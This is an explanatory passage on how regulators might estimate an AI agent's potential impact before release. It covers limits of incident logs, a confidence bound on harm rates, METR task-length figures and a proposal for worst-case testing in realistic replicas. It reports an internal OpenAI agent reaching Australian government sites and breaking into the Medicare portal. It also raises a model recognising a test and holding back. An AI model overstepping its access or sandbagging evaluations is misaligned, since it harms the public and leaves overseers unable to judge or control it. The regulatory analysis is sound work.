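Logs and incident reports record the impact a system has had, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what impact it could have. A new system has little or no record, and an earlier system's good record is limited evidence about the new one. Suppose an inspector checks a million randomly chosen actions by deployed agents and finds no serious harm. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million. If the agents take 100 million actions a day, there could be about 300 serious harms a day. This calculation assumes that people will keep using the agents in the same way.

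Existing records probably understate what today's models could do. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that its model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. Hardly any turns in Claude Code lasted 45 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because one measures a task's difficulty for a human and the other measures how long the model runs. Still, it concludes that models can handle more freedom than people give them. A customer could quickly give a model more freedom by switching on automatic approval.

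To estimate a system's potential impact, a regulator could start from the permissions it will have and the number of copies that will run. The regulator could then require tests in a realistic replica of the system's environment, with no human approving its actions and some access controls left faulty, and record the worst the system does. This estimate would be too high for a careful customer, and too low if the model recognised the test and held back. After release, records of actual use, such as how often people intervene, would help correct it.

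Even a test at the point of release may come too late. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the company's models reached the Australian government's websites during internal training and evaluation. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. The regulator would need an estimate of such an agent's potential impact before the developer first connected it to the internet.
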